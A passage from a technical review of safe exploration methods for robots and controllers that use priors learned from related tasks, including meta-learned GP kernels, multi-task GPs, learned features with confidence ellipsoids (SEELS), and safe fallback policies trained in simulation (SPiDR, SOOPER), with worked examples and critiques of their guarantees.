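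Testing every combination of lengthscale and variance would take too long, so the second step uses a frontier search. A longer lengthscale or a smaller variance makes the intervals narrower, which improves sharpness but can only hurt calibration, so one test lets the search skip many combinations. If a lengthscale of 0.4 with a variance of 3 passes, every combination with a shorter lengthscale and a larger variance would also pass, but with wider intervals. If a lengthscale of 0.8 with a variance of 2.5 fails, every combination with a longer lengthscale and a smaller variance would also fail. The search keeps testing between the frontiers of passing and failing combinations, and on one problem it came very close to the best passing kernel after 20 tests.

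The team tested SaMBO on two artificial problems, built from standard test functions with random variations, and on a simulated robot, a linear axis for inspecting silicon wafers. The aim was to tune the robot controller's three gains to reduce the position error while keeping the highest frequency in the error signal below a limit, since fast vibrations can damage the machine. The tasks were movements of 10 micrometres to 10 millimetres.

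| | Camelback functions | Eggholder functions | Simulated linear axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Offline tasks | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Readings per task | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Offline readings in total | 4,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Rounds on each new task | 100 | 200 | 200 |

In all three, SaMBO got close to the best safe setting much sooner than SafeOpt and GoOSE did without meta-learning, and no run violated the constraint. The comparison was demanding because the baselines also benefited from the offline data, through the kernel chosen by the frontier search. The difference therefore shows what the learned mean and kernel add to a well-chosen ordinary kernel.

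The trials saved on new tasks must be weighed against thousands of offline readings. If SaMBO saved 100 trials on every new movement length, it would take 80 new tasks to offset 8,000 offline readings. A company that already has the records needs no extra readings, but one that must collect them for this purpose has only moved the measurements to other machines. The three problems had at most three inputs, so they provide little evidence of how the saving changes with dimension.

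To test safety on the linear axis, the team ran GoOSE for 200 rounds with each kernel in a grid of lengthscales and variances. They did this in simulation because they also wanted to see which kernels lead to violations. None of the kernels that had passed the calibration test did. They tested the full method on at least four new tasks per problem, with five runs each. Runs on the same task share the same constraint function, so this is closer to a sample of four than of twenty. If a third of all new tasks were dangerous for SaMBO, there would still be a 20% chance that four in a row went well.

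The calibration test never checks an interval at an unsafe setting, where an overoptimistic interval is harmful. The offline data came from cautious SafeOpt runs and contained only safe readings, as real records usually would. The test also checks the ordinary GP rather than the learned prior that the optimiser later uses, so SaMBO relies on the divergence term to preserve calibration.

SaMBO's guarantee is thus empirical. Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem would apply to a learned kernel if the learner fixed the kernel before the first trial and knew a bound B on the new function's norm under that kernel. But B is even harder to choose for a kernel made from a neural network than for a Matérn kernel. SaMBO instead chooses β so that the confidence interval at a single input contains the true value with the desired probability. Rothfuss and colleagues state that the method may be unsafe if there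 is too little offline data or if the old tasks differ systematically from the new one.

### Keeping the old data in the model

Once a meta-learner has trained its prior, it no longer uses the old readings. A multi-task GP keeps them and predicts the new task from old and new readings together. It treats the functions of all tasks as one function with the task number as an additional input. A common kernel for this is

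k((x, i), (x′, j)) = c_ij k(x, x′)

where c_ij says how strongly tasks i and j are related. Li, Rakitsch and Zimmer (2022), in *Safe Active Learning for Multi-Output Gaussian Processes*, used joint GPs for several outputs of one system, where the learner could also choose which output to measure. For several tasks, *No-regret Algorithms for Multi-task Bayesian Optimization* (2020) contains the first performance bounds that take the relation between tasks into account.

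A joint GP can certify settings far from anything the learner has tried on the new machine. Suppose the safety margin has the drone's prior standard deviation of 0.25 on both an old and a new machine, and the correlation between the machines is ρ. At some distant setting, the old machine's margin is known to be 0.30. Before any nearby trial on the new machine, the GP predicts a margin of 0.30ρ with a standard deviation of 0.25√(1 − ρ²). With β = 2, this gives:

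| Correlation ρ | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Lower end of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.22 | −0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Above a correlation of about 0.86, the lower end is positive and the learner may try the setting at once.

Learning the prior from related tasks removes a restriction of SafeOpt, which cannot cross a band of dangerous settings. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (2024) proves a limit on how far from its readings an ordinary GP can certify settings as safe. Far from all readings, the GP reverts to its zero-mean prior, so it cannot certify anything there if the safety limit is near zero. In one example with ten readings and a lengthscale of 0.126, the learner can never certify a setting more than 0.56 from the nearest reading, so it cannot reach the second safe region, which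 is more than 0.7 away.

In the paper's preferred model, the new task is the old task plus a difference, and each has its own kernel. This is residual learning with a GP for the old task in place of the nominal model. Unlike a fixed nominal model, the GP adds its uncertainty about the old task to the prediction.

Joint GPs are slow when there are many old readings, because computing time grows with the cube of the total number of readings. If the kernel parameters of the old task stay fixed, the learner can do most of this work before the experiment. The paper compares this shortcut with full refitting, a more flexible joint GP, a prior meta-learned by the method of Rothfuss and colleagues, and an ordinary GP. The first three numeric columns show the average number of separate safe regions each learner visited. The last shows the time taken to fit the model at the end of a test on engine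 data.

| | One input | Two inputs | Branin function | Fitting time, engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint GP with shortcut | 1.79 | 2.77 | 2 | 9.6 s |
| Joint GP, refitted in full | 1.78 | 3.00 | 2 | 125 s |
| More flexible joint GP | 1.78 | 2.68 | 2 | 616 s |
| Meta-learned prior | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1 | none |
| Ordinary GP | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1 | 4.7 s |

The joint GPs reached several regions, while the other two mostly stayed where they started. However, the test problems favored the joint GPs. In each problem, part of every safe region of the new task was also safe in the old task, so the old data helped locate those regions. There was also only one old task, which is very little for meta-learning. The F-PACOH penalty has its greatest weight when n is 1, which probably kept the learned prior close to an ordinary GP. The results could differ with 40 old tasks.

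The engine test used measurements from one engine under two operating conditions, with 500 readings from the old condition and a limit on temperature. The safe settings were not clearly split into separate regions, so the ordinary GP eventually found most of them, but the joint GPs needed far fewer trials. The meta-learned prior again failed to generalise to the whole safe area.

### Certifying with an unknown correlation

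In the two-machine example, the learner may try the distant setting if the correlation is 0.9 but not if it is 0.8. Certification therefore depends on a correlation that the learner has to estimate from the first few trials.

Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler (2023), in *Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, extended the safety intervals to cover this uncertainty. They build on *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021), which does the same for unknown lengthscales. Their learner starts with a probability distribution over all possible correlations, updates it with the data and takes a range that contains the true correlation with probability 1 − δ. It then replaces the confidence factor β by

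c₁ β + 2 c₂ ‖y‖ / σ

where ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared readings and σ is the noise level. The number c₁ allows for a standard deviation that is larger under another plausible correlation, and c₂ allows for a different mean. Both are at least 1. The theorem assumes that the functions are draws from the joint GP, whereas Chowdhury and Gopalan assume a norm bound.

The second term is very large in practice. With 100 readings of typical size 1 and a noise level of 0.1, it is at least 200, so the learner could certify almost nothing. It also grows with every reading from a simulator or an old machine, although those readings are supposed to help.

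In their tests, Lübsen and colleagues set c₂ to zero, fixed β at 2 and chose the other parameters so that optimisation without the extra tasks was safe. The theorem does not cover this version. They argue that the full bound protects all tasks, while only the real system needs protection. But the omitted term covers errors in the mean. In the example, if the learner assumes a correlation of 0.9 when the true value is 0.5, it predicts a margin of 0.27 instead of 0.15.

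In simulations, that version tuned the controllers that keep a chain of lasers synchronised at the European XFEL, an X-ray facility near Hamburg. Two inaccurate models of the system served as the extra tasks. For each trial on the "real" system, the learner ran 15 on the models, where it could try unsafe settings without damage. These runs can show where the safety limit lies, but SaMBO's records cannot because they contain only safe trials. The learner found the best setting at every level of model error, though larger errors meant more trials. With five lasers and errors of up to 10%, it needed fewer trials and found better settings than two safe methods that used no extra tasks.

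### Negative transfer

Negative transfer occurs when data from other tasks make a learner worse than it would be without them. In ordinary optimisation, it wastes a few trials. In safe exploration, it can also lead the learner to certify a dangerous setting. If the new machine in the example has a true margin of −0.1 at the distant setting, an ordinary GP would never allow the trial, whereas the joint GP with a correlation of 0.9 allows it immediately.

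An unrelated task can easily look related when there are few readings. Suppose the learner uses the ordinary correlation coefficient to compare the old and new machines' margins at a few settings, and the margins are in fact independent. The estimated correlation exceeds 0.86 in 17% of cases with three settings and in 3% of cases with five, which is still too many for a learner with δ = 1%.

The standard way of fitting joint GPs also introduces errors. Hvarfner, Daulton and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, found that it misestimates the correlation even when the new function is a shifted and rescaled copy of the old one. One cause is that the marginal likelihood limits how much can be learned about the correlation from each reading. The other is standardising each task by subtracting the average of its readings and dividing by their standard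 deviation. With few readings, these averages are inaccurate, so the two tasks no longer line up.

Safe exploration is likely to make the misalignment worse, because the first readings all come from a small, safe part of the domain. Suppose two machines are identical, and the old one's margins have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 over the whole domain. The new machine's first readings, taken around the safe starting point, are all near 0.3. Standardising each machine's data separately gives a value at that point of +1 for the old machine and about 0 for the new one, even though the machines are identical.

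Meta-learned priors avoid this problem because the learner does not estimate any correlation during exploration. But the learner also cannot detect a mismatch, because the kernel stays fixed and surprising readings do not widen the error bars. With a joint GP, the estimated correlation can fall as evidence accumulates, but the learner may already have tried the distant setting by then. *Global Safe Sequential Learning* predicts no benefit from transfer when the correlation is absent or the old data do not reach the new task's safe region.

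### Pretrained policies and real accelerators

A prior can also supply the training data for a rule that chooses trials. *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition* (Li, Toussaint and colleagues, 2025) draws many artificial functions from GPs and trains a neural network to pick informative and safe measurements on them. On a real system, the network then chooses each measurement in a single pass, which is orders of magnitude faster than updating a GP and searching its safe set. This helps when the GP computation would be too slow for the machine. However, the learner no longer calculates an interval at each step, so it has no certificate to check. Safety then depends on how well the network learned to choose safe measurements and on whether the real function resembles the artificial ones.

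Most of the methods so far ran only in simulation or on recorded data. Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues (2026) used such priors on a working particle accelerator at Los Alamos, without a certificate. In *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE*, they adjusted the accelerator's radio-frequency settings using prior knowledge from simulations and historical data. They note that ordinary Bayesian optimization can make large, abrupt changes that may be unsafe. Their method therefore uses it only for the first part of the search, then switches to extremum seeking, which makes small oscillating changes and moves the settings in the direction that improves the result. The method reduced particle losses at the end of the accelerator by about 25% with different combinations of simulated and historical data.

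Other recent work learns a whole policy from related tasks. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their policy stays safe throughout its adaptation to a new task, and test it on simulated locomotion and navigation. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) also proves safety on the new task and tests its method on grid-world navigation. But many such methods limit only the expected cost, so the system can still enter a dangerous state on a particular run. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) instead requires safety at every state the system visits. Its policy depends on both the system's state and what has been learned about the task so far, so it can act more cautiously while the task is still uncertain.

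## Learned features with a few weights adapted online

SaMBO's safety guarantee was only empirical, because nobody could choose a norm bound B for its neural-network kernel. Data from related tasks can also produce a simpler model, for which the bound follows from the prior. The learner trains a neural network offline on many systems, and the network turns each state and command z = (x, u) into a list of d features φ(z). On a new system the learner freezes the network and estimates only d weights w, so that the residual is

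g(z) = φ(z)ᵀ w

The pendulum equation with unknown coefficients had the same form, but there an engineer wrote down the features.

### Training a network for fast updates

This method is called ALPaCA and comes from Harrison, Sharma and Pavone (2018), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Efficient Online Bayesian Regression*. It starts from a normal prior for the weights with mean w₀ and covariance σ²Λ₀⁻¹, where σ² is the noise variance and Λ₀ expresses how certain the prior is. After t measurements with inputs zᵢ and observed residuals rᵢ, Bayesian linear regression gives

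Λ_t = Λ₀ + Σᵢ φ(zᵢ) φ(zᵢ)ᵀ

w_t = Λ_t⁻¹ (Λ₀ w₀ + Σᵢ φ(zᵢ) rᵢ)

The predicted residual at z is φ(z)ᵀ w_t, with standard deviation s(z) = σ √(φ(z)ᵀ Λ_t⁻¹ φ(z)). Processing each new measurement takes on the order of d² operations, regardless of how many came before it.

Like the pendulum model, this one is a GP. Its mean is φ(z)ᵀw₀ and its kernel is

k(z, z′) = σ² φ(z)ᵀ Λ₀⁻¹ φ(z′)

*ALPaCA vs. GP-based Prior Learning* (Wu, 2020) proves that this GP and the weight equations above give identical predictions after conditioning on any dataset. The kernel's function space has at most d dimensions, while a squared-exponential kernel's has infinitely many.

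Offline training imitates what will happen on a new system:

1. Pick an earlier system at random, and a random number t of its measurements.
2. Update the weights with those t measurements, using the equations above.
3. Predict the system's remaining measurements and score the predictions by their log probability density.
4. Adjust the network, w₀ and Λ₀ to improve the score.

Harrison and colleagues tested this on sine waves with random amplitude A and phase b. One reading was enough for a good estimate almost everywhere, and after five readings hardly any uncertainty remained. The same network trained without step 2 also had low uncertainty after a few readings, but its predictions were wrong.

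Wu shows that if all values of t are equally likely, ALPaCA's training objective amounts to maximising the marginal likelihood, which makes a flexible prior overconfident when there have been few tasks. F-PACOH adds a penalty against this overconfidence, but ALPaCA has none, and Harrison and colleagues leave open how many tasks it needs. In Wu's comparison, ALPaCA was faster, but GPs with a squared-exponential kernel predicted better across the data sets.

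### A confidence ellipsoid for the weights

Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, turned ALPaCA into a certified explorer called SEELS. The dynamics are

x′ = h(x, u) + g(x, u, ξ) + ε

where h is the nominal model, ε is bounded noise and ξ stands for hidden properties such as the mass of a payload. These properties vary from system to system but stay constant while the robot works with one of them. Each of the n state variables has its own features and weights. The theorem makes three assumptions:

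- **Representation.** For every system in the family, some weights w* reproduce the residual exactly, at every permitted state and command.
- **Calibration.** For a system drawn at random from the family, the prior ellipsoid contains w* with probability at least 1 − p for each state variable, where p = δ/(2n). In symbols, (w* − w₀)ᵀ Λ₀ (w* − w₀) ≤ σ²χ, where χ is the value that a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom stays below with probability 1 − p.
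- **A safe start.** The robot begins in a safe set of states, and a known controller can keep it there for every system in the family and every possible disturbance.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights of all n state variables then satisfy

(w* − w_t)ᵀ Λ_t (w* − w_t) ≤ σ²β²

at all times t, where

β = √(2 ln(1/p) + ln(det Λ_t / det Λ₀)) + √(χ λ_max(Λ₀) / λ_min(Λ_t))

Here λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. The ellipsoid also gives the usual interval for the residual, φ(z)ᵀw_t ± β s(z).

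The proof splits the error of the estimate into two parts:

w_t − w* = Λ_t⁻¹ Σᵢ φ(zᵢ) εᵢ − Λ_t⁻¹ Λ₀ (w* − w₀)

The sum over εᵢ is the effect of noise. A martingale inequality from the theory of linear bandits bounds it at all times at once, even though the robot chooses each input based on earlier results. This gives the first square root in β. The calibration assumption bounds the other part, which is the error of the prior. Each bound fails with probability at most p for each state variable, so the probability that any of them fails across all n state variables is at most 2np = δ.

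### Exploring until the goal is certifiably reachable

At the start, the ellipsoids may be too large for any certified route to the goal. Lew and colleagues therefore alternate between planning and learning:

1. Search for a plan that reaches the goal. For all weights in the ellipsoids and all possible disturbances, the robot must avoid the obstacles, respect its limits and end inside the goal region. If such a plan exists, carry it out.
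2. Otherwise, search for a plan that is equally safe but returns to the starting set. Among these, prefer plans with a high information gain, which is the sum of ½ ln(1 + φᵀΛ_t⁻¹φ) over steps and state variables.
3. Carry out the exploratory plan, update the weights and go back to step 1.

If the true weights are in the ellipsoids, the real trajectory is among those the planner has checked. The whole mission is therefore safe with probability at least 1 − δ, however long it takes. If an obstacle blocks the only route, the robot keeps exploring near its start.

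The team also proves that an exploratory plan always exists, since the robot can apply its known controller for one step. The proof has a small gap because an ellipsoid can contain weights that match no system in the family. With those weights, the controller might take the robot out of the starting set, so the planner could reject the plan. The robot can still use the controller, because the third assumption covers the real system.

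To find the states the robot could reach, the planner samples up to 2,500 combinations of weights and disturbances, simulates each and draws the smallest convex shape around the results. Each simulation keeps its weights fixed, so a heavy payload stays heavy throughout. The ellipsoids of Koller and colleagues allow a different model error at every step, and Lew and colleagues judged such methods too conservative to ever certify a route to the goal for their robots. But the planner's finite sample can miss the worst case, and the theorem assumes that the reachable sets are exact.

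### An arm and a free-floating robot

The first test used a simulated arm with three joints, which gave six states and three torques. The network supplied d = 64 features per state variable, and the masses and inertias of the links varied between systems. A light arm and a heavy arm each made two exploratory movements and then reached the goal without violating a constraint. A planner that ignored the uncertainty in the feature weights moved directly toward the goal, violated constraints and failed to reach it.

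A larger test simulated a robot that floats in a plane and carries an unknown payload, as it might on a space station. It too has six states and three commands, with d = 32. The total mass ranged from 25 to 60 kg, and the centre of mass could be up to 7.5 cm off in each direction. A run counted as a success if the robot kept all constraints and reached the goal. In the first series of 250 random problems, 93.2% of runs succeeded with δ = 0.1. The team then varied the noise and δ, with 250 runs for each combination:

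| Method | Success rate required | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEELS, δ = 0.1 | 90% | 93.2% | 90.0% |
| SEELS, δ = 0.2 | 80% | 93.6% | 89.6% |
| SEELS, δ = 0.5 | 50% | 93.2% | 82.8% |
| 128 random features, δ = 0.1 | 90% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| ignoring uncertainty in the weights | none | 19.6% | 37.2% |

SEELS met the requirement in every case, usually after two or three exploratory trips. With high noise and δ = 0.1, however, it only just met it, and the robot hit an obstacle in 7.6% of runs. With low noise, about 7% of runs failed regardless of δ. Lew and colleagues suspect that the sampled sets caused these failures, since the runs used only 1,000 samples, and if so, setting δ to 1% would not have made the robot 99% safe.

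The random features violated the representation assumption because they could not represent the dynamics accurately. As a result, the robot set off for the goal with far too much confidence after a single exploratory trip. This happened even though the team had also calibrated the prior on these features and used four times as many of them as learned features.

The team also ran SEELS on a real robot of about 16 kg that glides on air bearings over a granite table. They trained the network in simulation, with masses from 8 to 40 kg and a random sideways force to represent a tilted table. In the run they analyse in detail, the robot first drifted almost without thrust to measure the tilt. It then made two trips with larger forces to learn its inertia, and reached the goal without violating any constraints. A planner that ignored the uncertainty in the weights hit obstacles.

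Some hardware runs never reached the goal, in some cases because measurement noise and differences between simulator and robot had made the weights inaccurate, and in others because the gas tanks were too empty. The planner then found no route and the robot stayed near its start. Lew and colleagues do not report the number of hardware runs or training systems, so readers cannot compare the reduction in trials with the amount of data used offline.

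The offline training includes two penalties meant to improve the features. One pushes the network's weight matrices toward orthogonality, so that the features differ and their combinations cover more functions. The other penalises a prior and posterior that leave some weights very uncertain, which keeps the eigenvalue ratio in β small. With the second penalty, the robot reached the goal sooner on average and still met the required success rate. The ablation study did not vary the orthogonality penalty.

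### Why the confidence factor is usable

The formula has the same structure as Chowdhury and Gopalan's. The term ln(det Λ_t / det Λ₀) is twice the information gained so far, and √χ replaces the norm bound B. Since √χ depends only on d and p, nobody has to guess it. For the floating robot with δ = 0.1, p is 0.0083 and √χ is 7.4.

The information gain also stays small. With the drone's prior standard deviation of 0.25 and noise of 0.1, a thousand measurements can yield at most about 85 with 32 features and 990 with an arbitrary function. This limits the noise part of β to 13 instead of 45.

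Even so, β is much larger than the 2 or 3 that experimenters usually pick. In the best case, where the prior is equally certain about all weights, β starts at 3.1 + 7.4 = 10.5. Suppose exploration then raises the precision a thousandfold in three directions of the weight space and leaves the others unchanged. β rises to 12.9, but the standard deviation in those three directions falls by a factor of 32, so the intervals there become 26 times narrower. The method works despite the large β because a few measurements reduce the uncertainty at many states. The prior part of β cannot fall below 7.4 until there are at least d measurements, since fewer leave some direction unmeasured.

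In the arm experiment, Lew and colleagues used the β from their theorem directly. They note that with ordinary kernels the theoretical value is often too large, so experimenters replace it with a smaller one. Their usable β depends on the assumption that the model's features can represent the true dynamics. A squared-exponential kernel can approximate any continuous function, but a model with d features assigns zero probability to every effect outside their span, and no choice of β corrects that.

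How strong this assumption is depends on the system. It holds exactly for the sine waves, because

A sin(x + b) = (A cos b) sin x + (A sin b) cos x

so two features represent the whole family. It can also hold exactly for the simulated floating robot. In the equations of the simulator, the errors in acceleration are weighted sums of four quantities, namely the two forces, the torque and the square of the angular velocity. An engineer could have written down these features, and with d = 4 the prior part of β would have started at 3.7 instead of 7.4. The simulation thus tests whether a network can find a short list of features that exists.

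Often no such list exists. For example, the acceleration of a cart that carries a pole contains the factor 1/(M + m sin²θ), where M and m are the masses of the cart and pole and θ is the pole's angle. The graph of this factor against θ has a different shape for every ratio M/m, and no finite set of features reproduces all of these shapes exactly. The arm has the same problem, because its accelerations depend on the inverse of its mass matrix. A few dozen features may still approximate the accelerations very closely.

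Lew and colleagues sketch an extension for features that are off by at most Δ. It increases β by up to √t Δ/σ, because an error that always has the same sign does not average out as noise does. If Δ is as large as σ, the increase is up to 10 after a hundred measurements, which nearly doubles β. They did not use the extension, and argue from the success rates that assuming Δ = 0 was no real limitation.

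### What a validation set can show

Lew and colleagues point out that engineers can check both assumptions about the features before deployment, on systems held out of training. For calibration, this works well if the systems come from a simulator. With δ = 10%, the theorem allows the prior ellipsoids to miss the true weights of some state variable in 5% of systems. If the ellipsoids contain the true weights of all 59 held-out systems, an engineer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%. With δ = 1%, the same check requires about 600 systems. Few companies have records from 600 machines, and each record must contain enough data to determine the machine's weights.

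The representation assumption is harder to test because it covers every permitted state and command. A simulator can sample them all, but records of real machines come mostly from cautious operation, as SaMBO's did. Features can fit the gentle manoeuvres of every held-out machine perfectly and still miss an effect that appears only at high speed. The held-out machines also come from the same family as the training machines, so testing on them doesn't show whether the features fit a machine outside that family.

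### Drones in strong wind

The most convincing hardware results with such features come from drones. In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) assume that the air's force on a drone is a weighted sum of features of its motion, and that wind changes only the weights. They flew a drone for two minutes in each of six steady winds of up to 6.1 m/s, which gave them 36,000 data points. Training took five minutes on a desktop computer.

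During training, a second network is trained to predict the wind from the features, and the first network is trained to produce features that prevent this. Information about the wind then has to go into the weights, which the drone can adapt in flight. It updates them using the error in the predicted force and the drone's distance from the planned path.

The team flew a figure of eight in winds of up to twice the training speed. This table gives the mean distance from the planned path in centimetres:

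| Controller | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard nonlinear controller | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| fast adaptation without learned features | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| features learned on a different drone | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 |
| features learned on the same drone | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 |

Fast adaptation accounts for about two thirds of the improvement over the standard controller at 4.2 m/s and four fifths at 12.1 m/s. The learned features account for the rest. They were still useful when they came from another drone that weighed about half as much.

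O'Connell and colleagues prove that the controller is exponentially stable, so tracking errors shrink quickly and imperfect features add only limited error. They do not calculate before a flight whether the drone will stay within a given limit. The drone flew through gates only 25 cm wider than itself, but without a prior certificate that it would not hit them.

### Learning only the term in a barrier condition

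*Model-Assisted Probabilistic Safe Adaptive Control With Meta-Bayesian Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) combines learned features with barrier functions. It learns a single number, Δ(x), the error in the predicted rate of change of the barrier function, instead of the full residual. The learner therefore needs one set of weights per constraint, and the planner needs no reachable sets. The theorem requires the same representation and calibration assumptions as SEELS.

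The method was tested on a simulated point moving in a plane with an unknown drift and a circular obstacle. The network learned ten features from 20 earlier tasks with 30 samples each, and the new task supplied 20 samples from a safe path. The point then passed closer to the obstacle than with an ordinary GP, which was needlessly conservative. With three obstacles and no further sampling, the learned features yielded a path to the target, while the GP did not.

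This family was also easy to represent, because the drift always had the same shape and only its strength varied. With a fixed obstacle, a single feature would have been enough. In another test, the obstacle's radius was outside the training range, but the radius does not affect Δ.

The guarantee is also weaker in practice than SEELS's. Wang and colleagues call the β from their theorem too conservative and use 1.96 instead. With ten features and a failure probability of 5%, the theorem's formula gives at least 6.7 before any data are collected. Their proof only bounds the failure probability at twice the value stated in the theorem. They also adjust the prior mean to data from the new task and then use the same data to update the weights, which the theorem does not cover.

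### Systems that change during operation

SEELS assumes that the hidden properties stay constant. If a drone drops its payload, hundreds of earlier measurements keep pulling the weights toward their old values while the intervals remain narrow. *ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025) also freezes the features and updates the last layer by Bayesian regression, but at every step it allows for the possibility that the system has just changed. If the data support a change, it multiplies the precision of the weights by a factor below one. A factor of a quarter, for example, doubles the standard deviations, so new measurements count for more. The method tracks several possible histories of changes at once because a single odd reading may be noise.

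On a real quadrotor that carried a swinging payload and dropped it in flight, ARCADE recovered faster and followed its path more accurately than the methods it was compared with. Yadav and colleagues prove that its excess prediction error over a learner that knows when the changes occur grows logarithmically with time and in proportion to the number of changes. The controller uses the uncertainty to adjust its cost function, so the quadrotor flies more cautiously after a change, but neither this adjustment nor the bound on prediction error certifies that it will avoid an obstacle.

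Other recent work also combines adaptation with guarantees. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) adapts a learned model according to how surprising new data are and plans under probabilistic safety constraints. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) adapts a controller's gains to one hidden quantity within a single task, and attributes its strong stability guarantees to this narrow scope.

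Updating the model can itself use up the permitted failure probability. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), a filter that blocks unsafe commands uses part of this fixed allowance each time it tightens its bounds on the unknown parameters. Once the allowance is used up, the bounds stay fixed. The system remains safe and can still improve its control policy, but it can no longer use new data to justify bolder commands. SEELS uses δ only once per system, however many times it updates, because its ellipsoids hold simultaneously at all times. In both methods, the probabilities add up across systems. If a robot handles 50 payloads with δ = 1% for each, the combined bound on its failure probability is 50%.

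## Safe fallback policies from simulators and earlier data

Prior knowledge can also take the form of a policy, a rule that chooses a command in every state. Engineers train a careful but slow fallback policy in a simulator or on recorded data. The real machine then learns a better policy by trial, and switches to the fallback whenever the next action looks too risky. Berkenkamp and colleagues had to check their pendulum's certificate on a grid of states. With a fallback policy, the learner needs no grid because it only has to evaluate the states the machine reaches.

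Most of this work measures safety by a cost c that the machine incurs at each step, such as 1 for a collision. A policy is safe if

E[c₀ + q c₁ + q² c₂ + …] ≤ b

where b is the budget and the discount factor q, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. E is an average over runs, so if a crash costs 1 and ends the run, a budget of 0.1 allows a crash in roughly one run in ten.

### One policy for a whole set of simulators

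Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, describe the prior as a simulator h with a bound on its sim-to-real gap. The real system f may be any function with

|f(x, u) − h(x, u)| ≤ gap(x, u) for every state x and command u

If the simulator predicts a speed of 1.20 m/s and the gap is at most 0.05 m/s, the real speed can be anywhere from 1.15 to 1.25 m/s. SOOPER requires a fallback policy that stays within budget on every system whose gap from the simulator is within the bound. This bound is an assumption, like the norm bound B, and if it is too small, the fallback may be unsafe.

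The team trained the fallback policies for their simulated tests with *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025). This method builds on domain randomisation, the usual way of preparing a policy for a real robot. Domain randomisation trains one policy on many copies of a simulator with different masses, friction or motor strengths, and keeps the average cost across the copies within budget.

That is not enough for safety, even with good simulators. In a counterexample by As and colleagues, the budget allows a 55% probability of reaching a costly state. The more rewarding of two actions leads there with 55% probability in every simulator but 60% on the real system. For the other action, the probabilities are 50% and 55%. Training picks the more rewarding action, which breaks the constraint on the real system even though the simulators are off by only five percentage points.

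The team also derived a limit on how far the real cost can exceed the simulated one:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (q L / (1 − q)) × average distance

The distance measures how far a simulator's predicted next states would have to move, on average, to match the real ones. L bounds how much the expected future cost changes per unit change in the state. With q = 0.99, the factor is 99 L because errors add up over the whole run.

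Nobody can measure this distance before the real machine has run, so SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators instead. At every training step, several simulators with randomly drawn parameters predict the next state from the same state and command. The method computes the variance of these predictions for each state variable and sums the variances to get v. The training cost becomes c + λv, where λ is a weight, and any standard algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning can then train the policy. In simulated tests, eight simulators were enough to keep the cost within budget, and they barely slowed the training.

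The resulting policy is provably safe if λv is everywhere at least as large as the true gap term, taken for the worst simulator. A large enough λ exists if the real system is close to the average simulator and the simulators' predictions always differ by some minimum amount. But simulators that all leave out the same effect can agree and still be wrong, and increasing λ does not help where v is zero. The error terms in the proof also grow with the number of states, which is infinite for a robot, so the proof supports using the method on robots only by analogy.

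The team tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, with a cost of 1 whenever one of the robot's joints entered the outer quarter of its range. They trained all policies in simulation, then ran five trials on the car and ten on the robot. SPiDR stayed within budget on both. Ordinary domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but far exceeded it on both machines. On the car it also earned less reward than SPiDR, because it often overshot the goal.

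Simpler remedies failed. Setting the budget to zero in simulation did not make the real car safe, partly because the training algorithm could not find a zero-cost policy. In a separate simulated test, domain randomisation violated the constraint even after the team quadrupled the range of random throttle strengths.

The team chose λ partly through trials on the real machines. They picked a range in which λv is about as large as the cost, started with the largest value, and lowered it until the real cost came close to the budget. The first trial is safe if the starting value is large enough, but the trials at lower values have no safety certificate.

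### Handing over before the budget runs out

SOOPER lets the machine do better than its fallback policy. During each episode it keeps a running total of the cost. Before each action it adds F(x, u), an upper estimate of the cost of taking action u now and following the fallback policy afterwards. The machine may take the action at step t if

cost so far + qᵗ F(x, u) < b

Otherwise the fallback policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

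Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 10 and the machine has incurred a cost of 4. If F is 5, the total is 9 and the machine may act. A few steps later, the cost so far is 5 and the next action would pass close to an obstacle, so F is 6. The total of 11 is over budget, so the fallback takes over. The fallback is still expected to finish within budget because the previous check included the cost of handing over at this point.

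To compute F, SOOPER simulates the fallback policy in a model learned from all data so far. It uses the model's mean prediction and adds λ‖s‖ to the cost at every step, where s lists the model's standard deviations for the state variables. This penalty covers the worst system still compatible with the data, so the learner does not have to search for that system. The safety theorem uses the weight

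λ = C q (1 + √n) β / ((1 − q) σ)

where C is at least the largest possible cost per step, n is the number of state variables, β the confidence factor and σ the standard deviation of the noise.

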